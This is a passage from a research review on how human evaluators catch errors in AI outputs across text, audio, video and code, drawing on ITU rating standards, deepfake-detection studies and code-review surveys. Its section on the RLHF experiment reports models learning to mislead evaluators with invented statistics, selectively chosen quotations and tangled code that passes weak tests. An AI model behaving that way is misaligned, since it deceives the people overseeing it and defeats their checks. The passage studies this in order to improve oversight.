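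Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, built software that runs such tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers take a hearing test and show that they are wearing headphones on both ears. They also pick the better clip in each of four pairs, to check that their surroundings are quiet enough. The rating task includes "gold standard" clips, for which the experimenters already know the right answer.

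Naderi and Cutler tested whether this could replace a laboratory by repeating an older laboratory experiment on 50 kinds of damage to telephone speech. They drew 96 online votes for each kind, the same number as in the laboratory, and repeated the draw ten times. The average online and laboratory scores had a correlation of 0.954 and typically differed by 0.24 points on the five-point scale. That difference is small but could still change the order of two similar systems.

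They also tested four noise-removal models on five separate days, with new workers each day. The single-run ICC was 0.719 for the raw scores and 0.907 for each model's improvement over the unprocessed noisy speech. Workers were more generous on some days than on others, but this affected the processed and unprocessed clips alike, so subtracting one score from the other removed it.

| Check | ICC among submissions that passed | ICC among submissions that failed |
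|---|---|---|
| Gold standard clip | 0.705 | 0.063 |
| Quiet surroundings | 0.685 | 0.451 |
| Headset detected by software | 0.588 | 0.605 |
| All checks together | 0.719 | 0.286 |

The gold standard clips seem to have been especially useful, but the table probably exaggerates their effect. Only about 11% of submissions failed the default checks, so the scores in the failing groups came from fewer votes and would have been noisier even if those workers had been equally careful. Naderi and Cutler caution that they can't determine the exact effect of each check because the groups were unequal. The headset result is also inconclusive because the software recognized a headset in only about 40% of sessions.

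Checks can influence raters as well as filter them. An earlier ITU report on online testing, *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), cites a comparison in which online scores matched laboratory scores best when the check questions came with an encouraging message. It also cites a study in which unpaid volunteers were less likely than paid workers to finish the task, but those who finished gave more reliable answers.

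### Session lengths, training and rest

The standards limit the length of each session as well as the length of each clip. ITU says that a grading session in the small-impairment test "should not last for more than 20-30 min" and that a session for television pictures "should not last more than half an hour."

| Test | Length of each excerpt | Training | Session and rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSHRA (BS.1534-3) | About 10 seconds | Mandatory, covering all the test signals | No session length given |
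| Small impairments (BS.1116-3) | Typically 10–25 seconds | Up to three hours | 20–30 minutes, with 10–15 trials, then a rest at least as long |
| Television pictures (BT.500-15) | Often 10 seconds | Demonstration clips, then about five practice items that don't count | Up to half an hour |
| Online media tests (ITU's 2018 report) | Short clips | A separate training task | A couple of minutes per task |

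At the pace of BS.1116-3, a listener who alternated half-hour sessions with half-hour rests would complete 80 to 120 trials in an eight-hour day. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, a person could give 360 to 600 answers in half an hour. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but the comparison shows how much a developer would have to slow down to follow the strictest listening standard.

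ITU attributes some of these figures to experience and cites no specific experiment for them. They are sensible working rules, but they are not evidence that accuracy starts to drop after 30 minutes.

The limits for online tests also suggest that good design doesn't remove every difference between media. ITU recommends that an online test include at most 50 to 70 images, but at most 20 speech clips. It explains that short tests reduce exhaustion and technical failures, but not why the limit for speech is so much lower. Part of the reason may be that a clip takes longer to play than an image takes to look at. Whatever the reason, the same amount of attention yields fewer judgments of speech.

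### Scores depend on the other items in the test

The best-established weakness of these tests is that people grade an item partly by comparing it with other items they have seen or heard. This is unavoidable in MUSHRA because listeners have every version available at once, and the ITU acknowledges that they base their grades on the other versions as well as the reference. A system that scores 60 beside seven poor competitors might score 45 beside seven excellent ones.

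Four laboratories in different countries measured this kind of effect for television pictures, according to ITU's BT.500. They showed the same test pictures among others with either mostly mild or mostly severe flaws. In two of the three methods they tried, the test pictures tended to score lower among mildly flawed pictures and higher among severely flawed ones. The effect was strongest in a version of the double-stimulus impairment scale, where viewers grade only the processed clip.

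The laboratories found no such effect with the third method, in which viewers grade both the original and the processed version without knowing which is which. The result is the difference between the two grades. If the surrounding items raise both grades by an amount c, then

(original + c) − (processed + c) = original − processed,

and the shift cancels out, much as the daily differences in generosity did for Naderi and Cutler. This would not work if the other items changed how widely viewers spread their grades. A viewer who used only half the scale would also report half the difference.

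Adding observers doesn't remove an error they all share. BT.500 calculates the margin of error of an average score as 1.96 × S / √N, where S is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of observers. With S = 0.8, 15 observers give a margin of about 0.40 points, and 60 observers reduce it to 0.20. Neither margin accounts for a half-point shift in every observer's scores. ITU therefore warns against interpreting the scores from most of its picture tests in absolute terms.

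Anchors reduce this bias by putting some of the same items into every test. *Revision of Rec. ITU-R BS.1534* (Liebetrau, Nagel and colleagues, 2015) explains that studies had found limitations in MUSHRA that could introduce bias and error, and that a compulsory mid anchor was one of the main changes in response. Even so, ITU says that engineers should not use additional anchors to rescale MUSHRA results from one test to another. An AI developer who collected ratings of one voice model in January and another in June would have similar trouble comparing the averages. Having the same raters hear both models in the same session would be safer.

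### When the original is not the best version

Engineers designed MUSHRA and BS.1116 for systems meant to preserve a signal, such as audio compressors. The original is then the best possible result by definition, and any audible difference is a fault. Under the sample instructions for BS.1116, even a listener who thinks a version sounds better than the original should treat this as a perceptible difference and may grade it between 4.0 and 4.9, below the original's 5.0.

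Synthetic speech doesn't fit this assumption well. A synthetic voice can read a sentence with different timing or emphasis from a human recording and be equally good, or better. In a MUSHRA test with the human recording as the reference, listeners can't give a voice they prefer a score above 100. A listener who preferred the synthetic voice and gave the human recording 85 on more than 15% of the excerpts would be screened out as unreliable, although the developer especially needs the opinions of such listeners.

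ITU says that MUSHRA scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and that the results may be invalid if most systems score between 80 and 100, as several very good synthetic voices easily could. The test for small impairments is more sensitive near the top of the quality range, but it still counts every difference from the original as damage. Mean opinion scores don't use a fixed reference, since listeners rate each clip alone. However, the ratings depend on what each listener expects a good voice to sound like, and these expectations may rise as people get used to better voices.

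### Outputs with no reference

Much of what AI systems produce, such as a new song or podcast, has no original to compare it with. A more recent standard, ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (BS.2132-0, 2019), addresses a similar situation in audio engineering. It keeps MUSHRA's side-by-side comparison but drops the reference and the anchors. Listeners compare five to nine systems and judge them against an "internal reference," their own expectation of how the audio should sound. They can also rate specific qualities, such as distortion or how precisely they can locate each instrument.

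Without a hidden reference, the engineer needs another way to identify poor raters. ITU recommends about 20 experienced listeners and suggests repeating at least two items to check whether each listener scores them consistently. It also advises including systems of well-understood quality if possible. In its planning example, each listener rates seven systems on three excerpts, once for overall quality and once for each of six specific qualities. That makes 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 ratings, or about 49 minutes at 20 seconds each. Sessions should take less than two hours including breaks, and the sample instructions encourage a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

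Repeated items only show whether a listener is consistent. Someone who likes a confident narrator will probably like the same narrator again an hour later, whether or not the narration is true. For judgments of correctness, the closest equivalent to a hidden reference is an output with a known error, placed among the ordinary ones as P.808 does with its gold standard clips. If evaluators approve a recording in which the experimenters changed a drug dose, their other approvals deserve less trust. This method only tests for errors that the experimenters anticipated, and an evaluator who catches wrong doses may still miss a flaw in an argument.

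### Errors that short excerpts cannot show

The ten-second excerpt is one of the most effective features of these tests, but also their most serious limitation for AI oversight. It works well for flaws that are audible within a few seconds, such as a metallic voice, but a false claim may take a minute to explain, and a contradiction can span an even longer stretch.

Suppose the podcast with two contradictory dates lasts 40 minutes, with one date near each end. It divides into 240 ten-second excerpts, and an evaluator hears 24 of them, chosen at random. If one excerpt contains a loud buzz, the chance of hearing it is 24/240, or 10%. The chance of hearing both dates is (24/240) × (23/239), or about 1%. Even then, the evaluator might hear them in the wrong order, with many other excerpts in between.

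The tests also direct attention away from meaning. The ITU says that the artistic or intellectual content of MUSHRA excerpts should be neither so attractive nor so wearisome that it distracts listeners from detecting flaws in the sound. This is good advice for comparing compression systems, but an evaluator checking a medical podcast needs to concentrate on what is being said.

The standards do allow some longer material. MUSHRA permits longer excerpts when the test requires them, for example to follow a sound that moves slowly around the listener, as long as the engineer documents the reason. BT.500 includes single stimulus continuous quality evaluation, in which viewers keep rating the picture while it plays. These ratings should depend less on memory than a rating given at the end. But they record how good each moment seems, so they can miss a factual error, such as a narrator giving the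 wrong date, when the picture and sound are good.

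## The view that sound and moving pictures give evaluators more to go on

A transcript of a speech leaves out the speaker's tone, pauses and facial expressions. Audio preserves the tone and pauses, and video also preserves the facial expressions. On one view of rater error, these added cues give evaluators more chances to notice a problem, and this benefit usually outweighs whatever they forget while the clip plays. Accuracy should then rise from text to audio to video, which is close to the opposite of the order expected from the memory argument. Most of the evidence comes from detection tasks, so it bears only indirectly on errors of meaning.

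### The same speeches as text, sound and video

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested this view in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants, using deepfakes, which are recordings altered with software so that a real person appears to say something they never said.

The researchers used 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, averaging 21 seconds. Half were genuine. For the other half, the researchers wrote a script, recorded a voice actor reading it, and used software to fit the politician's lips to the new words. The set was also balanced between speeches that matched the speaker's public views and speeches that clashed with them, so asking whether he would say such a thing should have given readers little help.

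In the first experiment, 501 people saw each speech in one of seven forms, chosen at random. They knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned the right answer after each judgment. Another 41,313 people found the same test online and took it unpaid. This larger sample was not part of the registered plan, and the researchers knew nothing about these people except their answers. The third experiment, with 1,006 people, replaced the actors with a speech synthesizer trained on the two presidents' voices. These participants did not know how many speeches were fake and got no feedback until the end.

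| Form of the speech | First experiment, actors' voices | Online visitors, actors' voices | Third experiment, synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

(The visitors' 65% also includes silent videos without subtitles, and the audio figures for the actors' voices include clips with subtitles.)

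The order is the same in all three columns. In the first experiment, most of the improvement came from the voice. Audio alone was 24 percentage points better than a transcript, and the picture added only five more. Subtitles made no difference once people could both see and hear the speaker. With transcripts, the visitors scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the words alone seem to have misled them slightly.

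Richer media helped people recognize fakes more than they helped people recognize genuine speeches. The benefit also varied by speech. In the third experiment, people did significantly worse with the transcript than with the full video on 21 of the 32 speeches, and Groh and colleagues could not establish a difference for the other 11.

### Cues that appear only in combination

Signal detection theory has a standard formula for an evaluator who combines two independent cues:

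d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

An unbiased evaluator who is right with probability P has a d′ of 2z(P). In the first experiment, this formula gives 1.76 for audio and 0.99 for silent video with subtitles. Combining the two gives a predicted d′ of √(1.76² + 0.99²) = 2.02, or 84% accuracy, and participants reached 86% with the full video. With the synthetic voices, the same calculation predicts 69%, but participants reached 74%.

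The prediction is already on the high side because it counts the words twice, once as sound and once as subtitles. It is also rough, because real participants lean towards one answer or the other. Still, full video lets viewers check whether the lips match the voice, which neither half allows by itself.

Mismatches also helped people in a study of social media posts and news. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 785 people whether posts came from a person or an AI system. Sensitivity was 2.83 for social media posts that combined text with visuals, but 0.87 for posts with text alone. For an unbiased evaluator, that is about 92% and 67% accuracy. Participants often gave as their reason that the words and the picture didn't match in content or mood. Some of the images came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose successors make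 fewer obvious mistakes, so the gap may now be smaller.

An evaluator can check an AI system's work in the same way. If the narrator of a video says that a valve is closed while the picture shows it open, a viewer can catch the error without being an expert on valves, but someone who reads only the script cannot.

### What people notice without being asked

Evaluators don't usually start a task expecting a deepfake, so Groh and colleagues avoided any question about authenticity in their fifth experiment. They showed 200 people ten items each and asked what came to mind. All the fakes had synthetic voices. Three of the researchers then read the answers and marked those in which people said they suspected a fake.

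| Medium | Fake speeches that aroused suspicion | Genuine speeches that aroused suspicion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.2 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.2 |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% | 1.1 |

Listeners voiced suspicion of fakes almost twice as often as readers did, but they also voiced more suspicion of genuine speeches, although the latter difference was not statistically significant. The d′ values, calculated here from the two percentages, show that listeners were hardly better than readers at telling the two apart. Only the full video brought a clear improvement.

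Even so, about two-thirds of the responses to fake videos contained no sign of suspicion. Some of these viewers may have had doubts they didn't write down. But the result suggests that the 74% accuracy in the third experiment depended partly on the question viewers were asked. An evaluator whose instructions ask only whether a video is helpful or well made may overlook flaws that the same person would catch if asked to look for them.

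### Judging how well two people know each other

In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had raters decide whether two people in a genuine recorded conversation already knew each other or had just met. Half of the 96 pairs were strangers. Every pair discussed the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal which pairs knew each other. Separate panels of 92 to 94 people read, heard or watched 20-second clips, and each person judged 32 of them.

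Average accuracy was 50.0% for text, 56.6% for audio and 60.9% for video with sound. Adding the picture to the sound had a small effect, about 4.5 points, but the 95% interval of 1.9 to 6.8 points excludes zero.

This task is closer to oversight than deepfake detection is, because the right answer is a fact about what happened in the clip. The cues were also features of human behavior, such as how quickly people replied to each other, rather than defects left by software. However, Girard and colleagues chose the conversation topic so that the words would reveal very little. In ordinary conversation, friends mention shared plans and people they both know, so readers would probably have done better than chance. The result shows that voice and appearance carry information that a transcript lacks, but it is weak evidence of how much readers miss in general.

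Extra cues help only judges who use them. The best audio score among the AI models in the benchmark was 66.7%, by Google's Gemini Pro. Its score fell to 57.3% when it also had the picture, and no model exceeded 66.7% with video.

### Why pooling raters helped with video but not with text

Girard and colleagues also counted each clip's ratings as votes, with 25 to 35 raters per clip. The majority was more accurate than the average rater by 11 points for video and by about one point for text.

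The reason lies in what each vote contains. Suppose that three people vote independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.609, the average for video, the majority is right 66% of the time. If p is 0.5, the majority is right 50% of the time no matter how many people vote. Similarly, in the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging over raters improves reliability only if a single rater's reliability is above zero.

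| Medium | Average rater | Actual majority | Predicted majority of 31 independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 76% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 89% |

The last column shows how much better the majority could have done if raters' errors had been independent and all clips equally difficult, but these conditions didn't hold. The clips differed in difficulty far more than the raters differed in skill, and a few pairs misled most people in every medium. If only 40% of raters read a pair correctly, a majority of 31 will be right about 13% of the time, and adding more raters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

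A large test of AI-generated news footage shows the same limit. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reviewers judged 16,038 generated clips of events such as wars and disasters. All three of the first reviewers labelled 1,080 of these clips real, and two more reviewers then judged each of those. On average, a reviewer labelled a generated clip real 34% of the time, so if errors had nothing to do with the clip, both new reviewers should have labelled about 12% (0.34²) of the 1,080 clips real. Both labelled 633 of them real, or 59%.

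*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* reports a similar result for deepfakes with sound. Ten online workers judged each of 96 videos. Combining their answers made the verdicts more consistent but could not recover the manipulations that most of the workers had missed. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore expect more from extra raters when they can see or hear useful evidence, but adding raters will not expose a flaw that almost nobody can perceive.

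### Flaws that generators remove

The main objection to the case for richer media is that its best evidence depends on deepfakes being poorly made. If people catch them because the voice is stiff or the lips lag behind it, the advantage they get from sound and video will disappear as developers fix these faults.

The second experiment by Groh and colleagues supports this. They improved the deepfakes' visual quality and gave each one either an actor's voice or a synthetic voice. The 302 viewers were 83% accurate on fakes with actors' voices and 72% accurate on fakes with synthetic ones. Sound's lead over text also shrank, from 24 points in the first experiment to seven in the third, where all the fakes had synthetic voices. The loss of feedback may explain part of the smaller lead, but not the difference between 83% and 72%, since the same people judged both kinds of fake under the same conditions.

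In the third experiment, participants still did 16 points better with video than with transcripts. But those fakes changed only a speaker's mouth and voice, and newer systems generate whole scenes. Three later studies tested people on fully generated videos.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature. Overall accuracy was 60%. People recognized as AI-generated 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. Each method contributed only six clips.

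In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%.

In the crisis-footage test, 20 reviewers judged real videos and clips made by nine generators, each starting from the first frame of a real video. The reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of generated clips and 71.9% of real ones. Unlike participants in the other studies, they could also answer "uncertain."

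| Study | Fakes recognized | Genuine clips recognized | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, actors' voices | 83% | 86% | 2.0 |
| Groh and colleagues, synthetic voices | 72% | 86% | 1.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 71.9% | 1.0 |

The studies in this table differ in too many ways besides generator quality to show that better generators steadily reduced accuracy. Viewers of the political speeches knew both presidents' faces and voices well. The clips in *Synthetic Realities* and *Sure Enough to Share?* had no sound, so people lacked the cue that had helped most with the speeches. People also sometimes do badly on older fakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested 110 people on two older collections of deepfakes with sound and found accuracies of 63.3%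 and 59.5%. The participants learned the right answer after each video, but when they later judged the same videos again, they got only about 68% right.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In the crisis-footage test, reviewers recognized an average of 68.6% of clips from open-source generators but 52.9% of clips from closed-source ones. They recognized only 40.7% of clips from Seedance 2.0, the most convincing generator. All 20 reviewers did worse on the closed-source systems, so a few careless reviewers don't explain the gap. Recognition depends heavily on the generator, so a rate measured on one system may not hold for the next.

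Forgetting is unlikely to explain these low scores. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* could replay each clip as often as they liked, and the videos in *Sure Enough to Share?* played in a loop. Most viewers probably failed to find a reliable flaw even though they could watch the clips repeatedly.

None of the three recent studies showed the same material as text, however, so they can't establish how much of video's advantage over text remains. An earlier comparison across media suggests that this advantage may be small. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), more than 3,000 people averaged below 50% accuracy on images and no higher than 60% on any other medium. But in *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked out the AI-generated clip from a pair, and did best when they had visual cues. This task is easier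 than judging a single clip, because observers can compare the two and know that exactly one is fake.

The objection is also weaker when the evaluator isn't looking for signs of a machine. Suppose a company wants to know whether its voice assistant interrupts callers or sounds impatient with them. These faults are part of the assistant's behavior, and a transcript may not show them. A more realistic voice wouldn't hide them and might make them easier to recognize, as the raters in *FriendBench* recognized familiarity from ordinary human speech.

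### The realism heuristic

Some researchers expect richer media to make evaluators less careful because of the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people trust whatever looks or sounds like a direct record of the world. This shortcut would lead people to believe a false claim more readily in a video than in a text, unless the video has obvious flaws.

Several findings support the concern that images and video can make false content more believable. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites evidence that disinformation is more credible with an image than without one, and that a written rebuttal makes it less credible but doesn't remove the image's advantage. Specialists seem to share the concern. The 54 experts surveyed for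 *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) rated video deepfakes as the most threatening kind of disinformation overall and text as the least, although they rated text highest for health topics. The ratings reflect experts' fears and don't measure how often people were deceived.

Other findings count against this view. A study of six political deepfakes and nine genuine videos, also cited by Groh and colleagues, found no difference between video, audio and text in how well people told true from false. Video also has only a modest advantage over text in political persuasion, according to MIT News. The viewers in *Sure Enough to Share?* did not lean towards calling videos genuine. *Synthetic Realities* reports that participants leaned towards calling clips AI-generated, but its averages imply that they gave that answer for only about 47% of clips, when half were AI-generated.

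People can also doubt unaltered videos. Reviewers in the crisis-footage test labelled 22.8% of real clips as generated. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that some participants who watched an unaltered video thought it had been digitally altered.

Some people may rely on the shortcut even if the average participant doesn't. Xue and colleagues asked participants how certain they were of each judgment. Those whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were more inclined to call videos genuine and more willing to share them with family or friends. The least accurate quarter got 45% right but reported an average certainty of 62%, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and reported 67%. These correlations don't show that overconfidence caused the sharing, but they suggest that developers shouldn't give raters much extra weight just because they sound sure.

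The fourth experiment by Groh and colleagues helps explain how the heuristic can be right even though people usually detect fakes better in video. They took genuine footage of the two presidents and, in some clips, replaced the voice with that of an actor reading the same words, so the picture was always realistic. The 206 participants judged whether the voice was real, either from the sound alone or with the footage.

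Overall accuracy was about 80% in both conditions, but the mistakes were different. With sound alone, people recognized the actor 85% of the time and the president 76% of the time. With the footage, they recognized the actor 75% of the time and the president 84% of the time. The false acceptance rate for the actor's voice therefore rose from 15% to 25%, while sensitivity stayed at about 1.7. The footage made people more trusting but no better at telling the voices apart.

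Richer media can therefore have two effects. They raise evaluators' sensitivity if the extra sound or picture contains evidence of the fault, as it did when the lips didn't fit the voice. They can also make evaluators less suspicious, and this effect remains when the extra material is flawless. As generators improve, the first effect should shrink for any fault that doesn't show in the picture, while the second may not. Adding a lifelike presenter to a spoken answer could then lead evaluators to accept more wrong answers.

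## The view that content matters more than medium: errors of meaning in text and code

On a fourth view of rater error, errors of meaning are the hardest to catch, and the medium has little to do with how often people miss them. A drug dose that is ten times too high is an error of meaning. It looks and sounds just like a correct dose, so an evaluator will notice it only by knowing the drug or checking a reference. A metallic ring in a synthetic voice, by contrast, is a perceptual error, because an evaluator can find it by listening closely.

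Text and code are a good test of this view because they are easy to reread. Much of the most demanding work that AI systems produce, such as long arguments and computer programs, also takes these forms. If people miss a false claim in an essay as well as in a podcast, the audio format isn't the main problem.

### Missing an error in plain view

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people judge very short pieces of code. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a given condition. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged about ten assertions written by AI models. Each assertion appeared next to the function it was supposed to describe.

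The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also wrongly accepted 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. They reported similar confidence, around 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

The most misleading example involved a function that returns the values two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The faulty assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it passed only if the function returned [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognized that it was right.

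Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who accepted it, because the programmers who caught the error may have spent some of the extra time on it after noticing it. In a follow-up study, where ten developers explained their thinking aloud, those who decided that an assertion was wrong often worked through a counterexample, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had.

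When a wrong answer is persuasive, rereading helps only if it changes what the evaluator understands. Otherwise, a clearer view can lower accuracy, as the earlier model of comparison from memory shows. Let Δ now stand for how much better the right output *seems*, so that Δ is negative when the wrong answer seems better. With Δ = −0.5, perceptual noise of s² = 1 and memory noise of m² = 4, the evaluator is right Φ(−0.20) ≈ 42% of the time. Without the memory noise, accuracy drops to Φ(−0.35) ≈ 36%, because the evaluator follows the misleading evidence more consistently.

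### How training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on persuasive errors, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions and one to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced each one.

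For the question task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage throughout, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have read one in full, which would have required reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

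For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

| Task | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
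| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The false acceptance rates cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators were only slightly better than chance on questions before RLHF. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they were worse than chance. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate.

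Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten programming evaluators still made more mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then looked at why the wrong answers had become more convincing. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which was easy to spot.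 The trained model argued more consistently and made subtler errors of cause and effect.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated loops and conditions. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written before training was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it ignored a necessary condition. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests instead, all of which the program passed.

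### How a wrong program passes simple tests

In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. One of the study's problems shows how little such tests can establish. People are queuing to buy 25-ruble cinema tickets, each holding a single bill worth 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money and must serve everyone in order. The task is to determine whether the clerk can give everyone the right change.

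Suppose that a model wrote this program:

```
def can_sell(queue):
    cash = 0
    for bill in queue:
        change = bill - 25
        if change > cash:
            return "NO"
        cash = cash + 25
    return "YES"
```

The program tracks the money in the till and returns "NO" if a customer needs more change than the till contains. An evaluator might try one queue that should work and another that shouldn't.

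| Queue | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | YES | YES |
| 25, 100 | NO | NO |
| 25, 25, 50, 50, 100 | NO | YES |

The program passes the first two tests. In the third, the till contains 100 rubles when the last customer arrives, and that customer needs 75 in change. But the clerk has already given away both 25-ruble bills, so the till holds only two 50s, which can't make 75. The program tracks the total amount of money when it should track how many of each bill the clerk has. Every line is visible and does what it appears to do, so the evaluator has to think about how the clerk makes change to find the mistake.

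The model in the experiment had a direct incentive to write programs like this. Wen and colleagues wanted a training reward that resembled human judgment, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Passing all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem, correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

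In one case, an evaluator was certain that a program was correct. The program had passed all four of the evaluator's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the complete set. A program with that pass rate on a large set would pass four randomly chosen tests only about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴). The evaluator's tests were much easier than typical ones, so passing them was much weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed.

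### What the experiment can and cannot establish

The lower error rates for programs don't mean that code is easier to judge than text, because the two tasks had different evaluators and models. The programming evaluators also had more than three times as long and could run the program, while people judging the answers had to search a passage. A fair comparison would need the same people to look for similar errors in both media, with enough time to examine each.

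Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training setup made the question-answering results largely unavoidable. They say the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right, and the model being trained was given such a short extract that 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer from it.

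A rerun of the training for the general reward model used the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the rerun used incomplete passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The rerun did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the improved model's remaining errors.

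The programming result has held up better. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The original researchers reply that many companies have to shorten inputs this way, and that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long source.

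The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on how well the evaluators judged the answers. However those answers were produced, evaluators who had three minutes and access to the source approved about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

### What reviewers of AI-written code rely on

Professional reviewers usually know the project and can ask questions about a change, so they may rely on different evidence. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each person answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI, including what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it.

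| Main reason to approve | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |

(The difference for explanations was not statistically significant.)

For complicated logic, 65% of reviewers said they would run or inspect the tests if AI wrote the code, compared with 52% if a human wrote it. But only 15% said they would trust AI output because its tests passed. They seem to treat tests as a way to investigate the code rather than a sufficient reason to approve it.

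Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but contains hidden mistakes. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) reports that practitioners similarly complained that AI agents present every part of a change as equally reliable, even if some parts are much less reliable than others. Reviewers then have to check all of it carefully.

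These surveys record what people say they do. Experiments suggest that people may treat AI-written and human-written code more similarly than they report. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents reported less initial trust in AI-written changes. But in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), where 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed correction, labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect corrections when the code was complex, whether the label named a person or an AI system.

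In another experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) varied the author's job title and a note saying whether the author had used AI, and found that only the job title biased the ratings. This is worrying for oversight because a bug is just as harmful when a senior developer writes it. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers added a fictional AI tool's label to human-written code. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but gave it much the same scrutiny.

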